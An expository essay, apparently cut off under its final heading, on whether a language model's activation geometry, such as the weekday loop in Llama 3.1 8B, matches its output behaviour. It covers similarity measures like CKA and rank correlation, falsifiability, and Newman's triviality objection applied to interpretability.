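# Testing whether a neural network's internal geometry matches its behaviour

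## What it means for a network's representations to mirror its behaviour

A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Interpretability researchers study those steps, often by treating the numbers inside the network as positions in a space and asking which positions are close together and what shape they form. In some language models, for instance, the positions for the days of the week form a loop in calendar order. Some researchers also claim that the shape inside a network corresponds to a shape in its behaviour, so that days with neighbouring positions are also the days the network tends to mix up in its answers. Whether any observation could show this claim to be false depends on what exactly has to match, and how closely. Two matching pictures of a circle can make the claim look obvious even when neither has been specified.

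### Activations, outputs and distances

*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a neural network as units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, which yields one number. Each layer works on numbers from earlier layers. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to improve the outputs. After training, the weights usually stay the same, while the numbers passing through the layers differ from one input to the next. Language models are more elaborate, but this description is good enough for what follows.

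An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. A representation is a pattern of activations that researchers take to carry information about something (philosophers often demand more than that). If a layer had only two units, one could plot each activation as a dot on a sheet of paper. The layers of a language model have thousands, and nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic of distance stays the same. For two activations *a* and *b*, take the difference at each position in the list, square it, add up the squares and take the root:

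$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

We can measure the distance between two points in a straight line. If the points lie along a curve, we can also measure along the curve by adding up short steps, which gives the geodesic distance. Where the curve bends back towards itself, two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve.

The weekday example comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", varying the day and the number, and recorded activations at layer 28. Many of these questions share an answer. For example, two days after Monday and three days after Sunday are both Wednesday. They averaged the activations for each answer to get seven points, one per day.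 The points form a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday and Thursday on the far side. Engels and colleagues had already described a weekday circle in language models in 2024.

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, although a user sees only a single word. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the probabilities of the seven days and combined all the others into an eighth class, "other". The model's behaviour on one question is then a list of eight positive numbers that add up to one. When the question is which day comes four days after Monday, most of the probability falls on Friday, and the rest goes mainly to nearby days such as Thursday and Saturday.

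That remainder matters more than its size suggests. To compare two output distributions *p* and *q*, the study uses the Hellinger distance, which takes the square root of every probability before measuring the ordinary distance, and scales the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model always puts 90 per cent probability on the right day and 5 per cent on each of its two neighbours. The outputs for Friday and Saturday are then 0.76 apart, those for Friday and Sunday 0.97, and those for Friday and Monday 1, the maximum. If the model instead puts all its probability on the right day, the outputs for every pair of days are 1 apart, and the distances no longer reflect the order of the days. Any loop in the model's behaviour therefore comes entirely from the small probabilities it puts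 on wrong days, so researchers have less structure to compare when the model is more confident.

### Relations compared with relations

The claim that a network's representations mirror its behaviour means that relations among its internal states correspond to relations among its outputs. The activation for Friday is a list of thousands of numbers and the output for Friday is a list of eight. The two lists don't resemble each other in any useful sense, but Friday's relations to the other days can correspond across the two. Let *a*ᵢ be the activation for day *i* and *b*ᵢ the output distribution for that day. One such claim is that *a*ᵢ is closer to *a*ⱼ than to *a*ₖ exactly when *b*ᵢ is closer to *b*ⱼ than to *b*ₖ. A pairing of items that preserves a stated relation in this way is called a structure-preserving map. Such a map may preserve only which items are neighbours, or it may preserve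 every distance.

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the relations among mental representations should mirror the relations among the things represented, even if no single representation resembles its object. A person's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to their representation of a rectangle than to their representation of a flash of green light. Shepard and Chipman called this correspondence between the two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism.

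Neuroscientists turned the idea into a routine measurement. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region's response to a stimulus as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the dissimilarity of two responses as the distance between their points. These distances form a square table called the representational dissimilarity matrix. For the days of the week, it would have seven rows and seven columns, with zeros on the diagonal and 21 distances, one for each pair of days. Researchers can compute a second table from another source and correlate the two sets of distances, which *The topology of representational geometry* describes as a comparison by second-order isomorphism. They don't have to match neurons in one brain to neurons in another, or to units in a model, because the rows and columns of each table correspond only to stimuli.

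### Mirroring the world, people, or the model's own behaviour

The second table can come from almost any source, such as another brain, a physical description of the stimuli, or people's ratings. This flexibility makes the word "mirrors" ambiguous, because it covers three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that representations mirror the world. Here the second table comes from the calendar or the colour wheel. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company whose staff co-wrote the weekday study, makes the broadest version of this claim, with examples ranging from months and numbers to the tree of life in a model of genomes. It proposes that neighbouring months, including December and January, appear in similar contexts in text, so a network under pressure to predict text efficiently ends up representing the months in a cycle. Testing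 this requires activations and a calendar, but not the model's answers.

Another claim is that representations mirror human judgements. Storrs and Kriegeskorte treat this as a test of networks as models of the mind. If a network is a good model, people should find two images similar when they produce similar activations, and should be unable to tell them apart when the activations are identical. They warn that good performance on a task is weak evidence here, since a network may give the same answers as people while using quite different internal representations.

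The remaining claim is that representations mirror the model's own behaviour, which is what "mirroring" means from here on. Activations and outputs come from the same network on the same questions, and the standard of comparison is neither the calendar nor human ratings. The closest precedents are studies that compare brain activity with the same subject's behaviour, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit review two with different results. In monkeys, a set of artificial shapes had much the same arrangement in the neurons of inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, as in the animals' own judgements of the shapes. In humans, responses in the same region and explicit similarity judgements both separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but the judgements also separated human from non-human and natural from man-made, distinctions that were not prominent in the brain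 responses. A system's internals can therefore partly match its behaviour, and a careful comparison can show where they differ.

Weekdays are a poor case for telling the claims apart, because all three comparisons would succeed and success in one proves little about the others. The calendar is a cycle. People who get the current day wrong most often name a neighbouring one, according to a 2015 study by Ellis and colleagues that Wurgaft and colleagues cite. The probability the model gives to wrong days also falls on neighbours. By contrast, Wurgaft and colleagues' 2026 paper also describes a small network that learned to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The wall at one end of the track and the goal near the other are far apart in the simulated world, but their activations are close together because both places look distinctive on screen. There the representation departs from the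 layout of the track, whether or not it matches the model's outputs.

The match with the model's own behaviour is the one that matters for predicting or controlling a model from the inside. Steering means changing an activation during a run to move the output in a chosen direction. The usual method adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation, which pushes it along a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this made the text less fluent or had unstable side effects. If the activations for the days of the week lie on a loop, a straight push from Monday towards Thursday cuts through the middle, where ordinary inputs never put the model. An engineer could use a reliable match between internal shape and behaviour to find a better route. Goodfire hopes for much more from a full understanding of representation and computation, including knowing exactly when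 a model will fail. The weekday case is far from showing that this is possible. Refusal and sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its user) have nothing like the calendar to check against, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether such concepts have a geometry that one could infer from behaviour at all.

### A version that could fail and a version that could not

Anyone who means to steer a model by its internal geometry needs the claim that this geometry matches the model's behaviour to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could conflict with it. The standard account of falsifiability is Karl Popper's. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalls comparing two kinds of theory in Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and photographs showing no displacement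 would have refuted it. By contrast, when Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained it easily, although he had never seen the child concerned. The theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one, and Popper came to see its ability to fit every case as a weakness. The more observations a theory rules out, the more a successful prediction supports it.

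A version of the weekday claim that could fail goes like this. Take Llama 3.1 8B at layer 28, average the activations for each of the seven answers, and measure straight-line distances. For every day, the two days with the nearest activations will be the two that receive the most leftover probability. There are fifteen ways to pick two days out of the other six, so for Friday alone the claim forbids fourteen of them. If Friday's nearest activations turned out to be those of Monday and Tuesday while its leftover probability went to Thursday and Saturday, the claim would be false. (The count flatters the claim somewhat. For Popper a prediction is risky when people who do not hold the theory would expect something else, and anyone who knows how text treats weekdays would expect calendar order on both sides anyway.)

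The claim that a model's representations mirror its behaviour cannot fail if it means only that some translation from activations to outputs makes the days correspond. With seven distinct activations and seven output distributions, one can always write a seven-row table that matches them by day, even if the activations lie in scrambled order. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* raises the same worry about neuroscientists who write that the brain "maps" or "mirrors" its surroundings, since with enough patience one can find a mapping between any two patterns. Popper did not think that irrefutable statements were meaningless or unimportant, and this one is true, but it tells us nothing about Llama because it holds for any model with a distinct activation for each day.

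Few researchers would publish the empty version of the claim. More likely, they start with a testable version and make it empty by adjusting it to the data. If the loop is scrambled at layer 28, they move the analysis to layer 20. If straight-line distances don't fit, they use geodesic ones. Each choice may be defensible on its own, but a claim that can be revised after any bad result rules nothing out. Popper described such rescues as always possible and always damaging to the theory, and his remedy was that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

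Deciding what would count as refuting the claim takes some judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that one genuine counter-instance logically refutes a universal statement, but that in practice a single apparent counter-instance is never conclusive, because it may be a measurement error. Averages over a limited set of prompts are noisy, so such errors are possible here too. If six days of the week pass the test and Sunday narrowly fails, the claim is strictly false, yet most researchers would say that it did rather well. Both reactions are reasonable, so the researchers have to decide how large a miss they will tolerate before they measure anything.

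## Degrees of structural match, from shared neighbours to equal distances

Researchers need to define a perfect match before deciding how large a mismatch to tolerate. Days can have the same neighbours in the activations as in the outputs, even if the distances between them differ. Mathematics has exact terms for these degrees of match, but researchers who study representations often use them loosely.

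### Structures and the maps between them

A relational structure is a set of items and stated relations among them. Each relation has a fixed number of places, which is the number of items it relates. Among days, "is next to" has two places and "is closer to one day than to another" has three.

Take two structures whose relations correspond, so that each relation *R* in the first has a counterpart *S* with the same number of places in the second. A homomorphism is a function *f* that assigns to every item in the first set an item in the second, such that for every relation

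$$R(x_1,\ldots,x_k)\;\Rightarrow\;S(f(x_1),\ldots,f(x_k))$$

A homomorphism may map several items to the same point, which can make the condition very easy to satisfy. Suppose a model gave the same output for every day of the week. All its output distances would be zero, so whenever one pair of activations was no farther apart than another, the same would be true of their outputs. An isomorphism rules this out because it pairs the items one to one, with none left over, and requires a relation to hold in the first structure exactly when its counterpart holds in the second.

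Even a claim of isomorphism is incomplete without a list of the relations the mapping preserves. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives the example of the whole numbers and the fractions. They are isomorphic as bare sets because one can pair each whole number with exactly one fraction and leave none over. They are not isomorphic as ordered sets, because there is always another fraction between two fractions but no whole number between 2 and 3. The seven-row table that pairs the days' activations with their outputs is likewise an isomorphism of bare sets only.

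Distances are numbers, so the condition on them is an equation. A function *f* is an isometry if, for every pair of items,

$$d_Y(f(x),f(y))=d_X(x,y)$$

and a scaled isometry if the left side equals *c* times the right side, with one positive constant *c* for all pairs. In the weekday case nobody has to search for *f*, because the activation for Friday goes with the output for Friday. The only open question is which relations survive this pairing.

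### Four claims and what would refute them

Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the activations for days *i* and *j*, and *B*ᵢⱼ the distance between the outputs for the same two days.

| Claim | Condition | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same nearest neighbours | For every day, the two days with the smallest *A* are the two with the smallest *B* | Friday's nearest activations are Thursday and Saturday, but its nearest outputs are Saturday and Sunday |
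| Same ranking of distances | *A*ᵢⱼ < *A*ₖₗ exactly when *B*ᵢⱼ < *B*ₖₗ | Monday and Tuesday are closer together than Friday and Saturday in activations, but farther apart in outputs |
| Distances equal up to scale | *B*ᵢⱼ = *cA*ᵢⱼ, with the same *c* for every pair | The ratio of output distance to activation distance is 0.5 for Monday and Tuesday, but 0.3 for Monday and Thursday |
| Distances equal | *B*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢⱼ | A single pair of days has different distances |

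Each claim implies those above it and rules out more than they do. The other six days can be ordered by distance from Friday in 720 ways. The claim about two nearest neighbours allows 48 of these orders, and the claim about ranking allows only one.

A weaker match does not imply a stronger one. In the invented model described earlier, outputs are 0.76 apart for days one step apart in the week, 0.97 for two steps and 1 for three. If the corresponding activation distances are 1, 2 and 3, the two rankings agree. But the ratios of output distance to activation distance are 0.76, 0.49 and 0.33, so no single constant converts one set of distances into the other. A similar mismatch is likely in any confident model when researchers measure straight-line distances, because the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as two outputs share no probability, while activations can keep moving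 apart.

We can't expect distances between activations to exactly equal distances between outputs, because activation distances depend on how large the numbers in that layer are and share no unit with the Hellinger distance. The strongest sensible claim is therefore a scaled isometry, in which the two distances are proportional.

### A lattice of criteria

No real measurement satisfies any of these conditions exactly, so a usable test needs more than a relation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a definition with four parts. They compare models with other models, for instance by giving an image to a vision model and its caption to a language model. A criterion in their sense consists of:

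- an observable, which is the relation extracted from each representation, such as each item's nearest neighbours or the full table of distances;
- a discrepancy, which is a number for how far the two observables differ, such as the share of neighbours not in common;
- a tolerance, which is the largest discrepancy that still counts as a match;
- a protocol, which covers the remaining choices, including how to preprocess the activations, which layers to compare and how to correct for chance.

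One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of representations that passes the first also passes the second. Shi and colleagues prove that the order in the table holds when the tolerance is zero and the protocol is the same. They also add two steps to it. The ranking of distances from each item separately falls between neighbours and the ranking of all distances. Equality up to scale plus an added constant falls between the ranking of all distances and equality up to scale.

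Some criteria don't fit on this single line. Their example uses four points near the corners of a rectangle about two units wide and one unit high. The top side is 2 long, and the bottom side is 2.1 long in one version and 1.9 in the other. In both versions, every point ranks the other three in the same order. A minimum spanning tree joins all four points with the shortest possible set of links. It includes both short sides in each version, but the third link is the top side in the first version and the bottom side in the second. The two versions therefore have the same neighbour sets but different trees, and other arrangements have the same tree but different neighbour sets. This branching is why the criteria form a lattice, in which any two criteria have a weakest criterion above both (passing both tests) and a strongest criterion below both (passing at least one).

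Tolerances complicate the order further. Suppose Friday's second and third nearest days are almost equally far away. A tiny measurement error can swap them, and the model then fails a strict test of neighbours while passing a lenient test of all distances, even though distances are the stronger observable. We therefore can't safely call a distance test stricter than a neighbour test without stating their tolerances.

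Shi and colleagues use the lattice to explain a dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation of reality. In its idealised form it implies agreement on all distances, which is at the top of the lattice. The main evidence was that larger language models share more nearest neighbours with vision models, which is a criterion near the bottom. Later studies applied different criteria to the same models and reached different conclusions. Some of the disagreement came from the protocol alone. Along the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and one distance-based score was 0.68 before a correction for chance and −0.85 after it, with the activations unchanged. The test included only three model sizes, so neither trend is strong evidence about model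 size, but the reversal shows that a result can depend heavily on a protocol choice that readers rarely notice.

The definition can be applied to representation and behaviour with little change, since it needs only two tables of distances for the same items. One table can come from a model's activations and the other from its outputs. Some agreement between these tables is expected because the model computes its outputs from its activations, whereas two separately trained models need not agree on anything. Meeting the criterion therefore does not establish how surprising the match is.

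### What the common scores measure

Researchers usually report a score rather than a pass or a fail. In representational similarity analysis, the practice Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, they correlate two tables of dissimilarities. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, divides this method into two choices, an inner function that compares items within each representation and an outer function that compares the two resulting tables. For the weekdays, the inner function gives 21 numbers in each table, and the outer function is usually a correlation.

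The claim a score can support depends on the kind of correlation used. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks of the distances. Pearson's correlation uses the distances themselves, but it is unchanged by rescaling them or adding a constant to all of them, so even a Pearson correlation of 1 doesn't show that two sets of distances are proportional. For example, the distances 1, 2 and 3 have a perfect Pearson correlation with 11, 12 and 13, although the longest is three times the shortest in the first set and only 1.18 times the shortest in the second.

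*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which compares vision networks with people's similarity judgements, uses Spearman's correlation rather than Pearson's on the ground that only Spearman's is scale-invariant. This seems to be a mistake, since multiplying all distances by a positive constant changes neither. A better reason is that Spearman's correlation is also unchanged by any nonlinear rescaling that preserves the order of the distances, which is useful when nobody knows how people's ratings relate to distances.

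Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is another common score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing layers and networks. In its linear form, one first subtracts the average activation from every activation. One then takes the inner product of each pair of items, which means multiplying their two lists position by position and adding up the results. This gives a table *K* for one representation and a table *L* for the other, and the score is

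$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, because all distances stay in proportion. The score reaches 1 only when the two centred tables are positive multiples of each other, that is, when the distances are equal up to scale. CKA is the only score here whose perfect value establishes a scaled isometry, but a score just below 1 does not establish one.

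Two representations can rank all their distances identically and still have a low CKA, because CKA depends on more than order. Shi and colleagues prove that CKA can come close to zero in such cases when the items vary along few directions relative to their number. They also examined 136 pairs of real vision and language models, first fitting one set of squared distances to the other with a scale and a constant. Allowing any order-preserving transformation as well reduced the typical discrepancy by only about a thousandth or less, so these pairs differed in the order of their distances too.

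Some scores are well above zero even when there is no match. If the day labels on one side are shuffled, the overlap between sets of two nearest neighbours still averages one third. CKA between two circles of seven equally spaced points also averages one third, by a formula in the same paper, so a CKA of 0.4 on the seven days of the week would be only slightly above chance. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations average zero under the same shuffling.

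### A high correlation without proportional distances

Suppose that seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. Along the circle, any two days are one, two or three steps apart. The straight-line distance between days *k* steps apart is

$$2\sin\left(\frac{\pi k}{7}\right)$$

which gives 0.868, 1.564 and 1.950. Each of the three values occurs seven times among the 21 pairs. The straight-line distances have a Pearson correlation of about 0.987 with the number of steps, and a Spearman correlation of exactly 1.

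The two sets of distances are still not proportional. If they were, days three steps apart would be three times as far apart as neighbours, or 2.603, but they are 1.950 apart, a quarter less. The constant that minimises squared error is 0.703 per step, which understates the distance between neighbouring days by 19 per cent. A researcher who had set a tolerance of 10 per cent on each distance would reject the scaled isometry, while one who looked only at the correlation would probably accept it.

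In the weekday study, Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to test whether distances along the activation manifold are proportional to distances along the behaviour manifold. These manifolds are smooth curves fitted through the activations and the outputs. They report correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and conclude that the curves are approximately isometric. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. This is good evidence that distance along the curve tracks behaviour better than straight-line distance does, especially for ages. But a correlation of 0.99 does not by itself show that the weekday distances are proportional, since the correlation can be 0.987 even when some of them are off by a quarter.

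Measuring along a curve also makes a high correlation easier to get. Distances along a loop add up, so the lengths of the seven steps between neighbouring days determine all 21 distances. If two loops pass through the days in the same order and in equal steps, their distances are exactly proportional, even if one loop is a flat circle and the other a crumpled wire. Differences in spacing lower the correlation, to about 0.91 if one loop has equal steps and the other has a single step twice as long as the rest. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore evidence of similar order and spacing, but little evidence of any further resemblance in shape.

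The weekdays in a real model are not equally spaced. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured the loop in the same language model with different prompts and found angles between neighbouring days ranging from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees, where equal spacing would give 51.43. This barely affects the weaker claims. Even two steps of the smallest size would total 88.66 degrees, more than the largest single step, so every day's nearest neighbours are still the days before and after it. The uneven spacing also adds a test of the stronger claims, because the gaps between neighbouring days can be ranked only if they differ. A match in ranking now requires the two neighbouring days with the widest gap in activations to have the widest gap in outputs as well, which cannot be predicted from the calendar alone.

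### Allowing a linear change of coordinates

Some researchers use "isomorphism" for a match that does not preserve distances at all. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, present TC-Bench, a collection of satellite images for testing whether vision models represent the physical state of tropical cyclones. Here the standard of comparison is the world rather than the model's behaviour. Let *y* be a storm's state, including its central pressure and wind speed, and *z* the model's activation for an image of the storm. The representation is structurally isomorphic to the physical system if

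$$z=Ay+\varepsilon_\mu(y)$$

where *A* is a linear map that never sends two different states to the same point. The same *A* has to serve in every regime *μ*, such as weak storms or intense ones. The remainder *ε* must stay within fixed limits in every regime, both in its average size and in how fast it changes as the state changes.

A linear map can stretch and squeeze, so this definition does not fit anywhere in the table of four claims. For example, if the weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at the far right, squeezing the circle vertically to a quarter of its height makes Tuesday's nearest neighbour Sunday instead of Monday. This squeeze is linear and reversible, so a representation can pass the linear test and fail the test of nearest neighbours.

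Yao and colleagues derive three weaker conditions from the definition, each of which can fail separately. A single linear formula must recover the storm's state from the activation, the same formula must recover changes in the state over time, and the recovered values must respect known physical constraints. They score each condition by its error in the worst regime. They found that the vision models gave similar activations to storms with central pressures of 905 and 915 hectopascals, which look almost identical from above. An average would hide this failure, and the same models had done well on data from a meteorological agency left out of training. A correlation over 21 pairs of weekdays is also an average, so it could hide one badly placed day.

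They treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for what they call scientific alignment, the broader goal that a model's internal workings correspond to physical reality. Failing is evidence against a representation, but passing could have other explanations. It is sensible to interpret a match between activations and outputs the same way.

The amount of data determines how much a linear test can rule out. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by any reversible linear change gives the same result for all representations with at least as many units as items, provided that no item's activation is a weighted sum of the others. TC-Bench has many images and few physical variables, so a representation can fail its linear test. The weekday study has seven averaged activations in a space of thousands of dimensions. Some linear map will take the seven output distributions exactly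 onto almost any seven activations, even if their order is scrambled.

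## Why a match with no restrictions cannot be refuted

A linear map can fit almost any scrambled order of the seven weekdays, but it could not do so with many more items. Collecting more data does not solve a different problem, which arises whenever researchers claim that a match exists without limiting which relations or maps count. This problem first came up in a dispute about physics.

### Newman's objection to Russell

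In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world only through its effects on our perceptions. He assumed that similar causes have similar effects, so that relations among perceptions mirror relations among the events that cause them. From this he concluded that we can know the structure of the physical world, but not what its events are like in themselves or which relations hold between them. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, reconstructs the objection, which runs roughly like this:

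1. On Russell's view, we know that some relation among physical events has a certain structure, but we don't know which relation it is.
2. In logic, a relation is a set of ordered lists of items. "Is next to" is the set of all pairs whose first member is next to the second. Any set of pairs counts as a relation, even if the pairs have nothing in common.
3. Given any structure and any collection with enough members, some relation among those members has that structure.
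4. Russell's claim therefore follows from logic as soon as we know how many events there are, and the only thing left to discover about the world is that number.

The third step is a theorem with a short proof. Take a set *U* with a relation *R*, and any other set *V* with at least as many members. Pair each item *u* in *U* with a different item *r*(*u*) in *V*. Then define a new relation *R*′ on the paired members of *V*:

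$$R'(r(u_1),\ldots,r(u_n))\iff R(u_1,\ldots,u_n)$$

This is the condition for an isomorphism, so *R*′ has the structure of *R* by construction. The proof uses no fact about *V* except its size.

Newman saw that a claim about structure can be refuted if it names the relation. For example, if we claim that acquaintance among the people in a room has a certain structure, we could be wrong, because we can't choose who is acquainted with whom. But anyone who can name the relation knows more than structure, and Russell had denied that we do. His thesis was therefore either trivial or false. Russell accepted this in a letter to Newman and gave up the claim that structure is all we can know.

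### Four activations made into a square

The same construction works on activations. Suppose a model's activations for the words "invoice", "otter", "rust" and "Tuesday" lie on a straight line, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10, and someone claims that they form a square.

We can define four pairs of words as linked: invoice and rust, rust and otter, otter and Tuesday, Tuesday and invoice. Each word is then linked to exactly two others, just as each corner of a square is joined by sides to two others. We can also set the distance between linked words to 1 and between unlinked words to √2. These numbers satisfy all the rules for a distance, and they make the four activations isometric to a square with sides of length 1. So requiring a stronger kind of match, such as an isometry instead of shared neighbours, does not prevent arbitrary matches. Four items can be arranged around a square in three different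 ways, and the same method can match the four words to any of them.

The claim is false if the relation must be straight-line distance between activations. The six distances are 1, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, whereas a square has four equal sides and two diagonals about 1.41 times as long.

Fixing the relation doesn't help, though, if a researcher may transform the activations in any way before measuring them. For example, some function sends the positions 0, 2, 1 and 10 to the four corners of a square in that order, and the straight-line distances between the transformed positions are then exactly those of a square. If the researcher can freely choose either the transformation or the relation, the claim that the words form a square can fail only if two of the words share an activation.

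### Any algorithm in any network

Besides looking for correspondences, researchers can change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. The theory of causal abstraction uses such interventions to define when a network implements an algorithm. Some translation between their states must make changes to the algorithm's variables and changes to the network have the same effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, this condition is as easy to satisfy as Newman's bare structure if the translation can be anything, despite the added requirement about interventions.

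One of their tasks shows how the test works. A language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other name.

To look for that variable, researchers fit an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts the activation *h* at some layer into a new list of equally many numbers. They set aside a few positions in the new list, *S*, to stand for the variable. They run the model on the sentence above (the base) and on another sentence in which the person named first is the giver (the source). They then put the source's numbers into the positions *S* of the base's list, convert the result back into an activation, and let the model finish:

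$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi_S(h_{\text{source}}),\ \phi_{\text{rest}}(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

With the same swap, the algorithm would treat Juana as the giver and answer "Kristi". The model passes the trial if it also prefers "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials the model passes. Researchers adjust φ to maximise this share on one set of trials, then report it on another set.

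The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as one could list all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
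- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task aligns perfectly with the network. The reason is close to Newman's. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, so a map can work like a lookup table. It finds the input, computes the value the algorithm's variable would have, writes that value into the positions *S* and stores everything else in the spare ones. After a swap, it looks up an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires; the third assumption ensures that one exists. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and admit that some of the assumptions can fail. For instance, the last layer of a language model may be unable to rank certain words first, whatever activation it receives.

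Such a map might exist but be impossible to find in practice, so the researchers tried to fit some. They compared maps that left the activations unchanged, linear maps that could only rotate or reflect them, and maps that were reversible neural networks. The language models came from Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to name the right person. But with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and it fitted untrained models with random weights perfectly. The model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task at about step 3,000 of training, yet an eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent at every step from the start.

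A network with random weights has not learned to work out who gave what to whom. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and this one doesn't, so the theorem does not guarantee these scores. The map itself probably produces them. It is a trained neural network, and it can learn to read the sentence pattern from one activation and write back another that produces the required name. Whatever the explanation, a near-perfect score on a trained model is no evidence for the algorithm if the same kind of map does equally well on an untrained one.

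The maps were scored on trials that were not used to fit them, so simple memorisation does not explain the scores. The maps generalised to these trials, but the scores were low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

The results were less uniform on a second task, in which small networks received four items and judged whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. Linear maps scored much worse at the third layer than at the first, which might suggest where the network stores the result of each comparison. With reversible networks as maps, that difference disappeared, and even untrained networks scored over 80 per cent on this yes-or-no task. One algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, because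 the first item seemed to be recoverable from the activations.

### Counting only natural relations

Newman called a relation like "linked" fictitious because its only property is that it holds between the items it holds between. We can't solve the problem by excluding fictitious relations if we know only the structure of relations, because we can't tell the fictitious ones from the real ones. Newman thought a distinction between important and unimportant relations would fail for the same reason, unless importance were an unanalysable quality of the world, which he found absurd.

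Interpretability researchers are in a better position than Russell because they have never claimed that relations among activations are unknowable. They can name a relation such as straight-line distance, compute it and accept the result. But several relations seem equally natural, including straight-line distance and distance along a fitted curve, and these two gave very different correlations with behaviour in the weekday study. Researchers who can choose between them after seeing the results have a little of the freedom that made Russell's claim empty, so they need to name the relation in advance.

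Votsis defends structural knowledge in another way. He concedes that claiming only that some relation has a given structure is uninformative, but says structural realists claim more. They discover relations among things they can observe, then ascribe the structure of those relations to the world. He compares this to counting. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but if we count two piles of objects and get 256, we have learned something about the piles, and we could have miscounted. Similarly, set theory gives us every structure of a given size, but we have to investigate to pick out one of them.

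This seems right about structures that someone has measured. It is weaker for the unobserved relations Russell needed it for, because inferring them from observed ones still depends on his assumption that similar causes have similar effects. Votsis calls that assumption questionable and sets it aside on the grounds that Newman was not attacking it. Researchers studying a network don't need the assumption, because they can measure the activations as well as the outputs. They also can't rely on it, because they want to test whether the two sets of relations mirror each other.

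Isaac thinks the triviality objection rests on confusing two levels of a claim of isomorphism, which are like the surface story and deeper meaning of an allegory. The first is an exact statement about mathematical models. The second is a looser statement about the things modelled, and it makes sense only if those things already have some structure and there is a reason to expect a correspondence, such as a mechanism that produces it. He points out that we could invent an ordering of the fractions that matches the ordering of the whole numbers, but this would convince nobody that the two have the same order.

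His main example is the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel on the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that nerve fibres carry the image on the retina to the cortex in an orderly way, so they assumed that cortical cells correspond to something in the visual scene, though they did not know what. They tried light spots, dark spots and other images without success. Then a slide pushed too far into the projector swept a line across the cat's view, and a cell fired. The cells were responding to moving edges at particular angles.

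Isaac's reply allows scientists to assert the correspondence first and find the relevant structure later. In this example, Hubel and Wiesel kept their assumption through every failed stimulus. They turned out to be right, but a false assumption could have survived the same failures. The demand for a mechanism also excludes little in a neural network, because the later layers turn activations into outputs in every model, including one with random weights, whether or not the geometries match.

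### Restricting the map to simple functions

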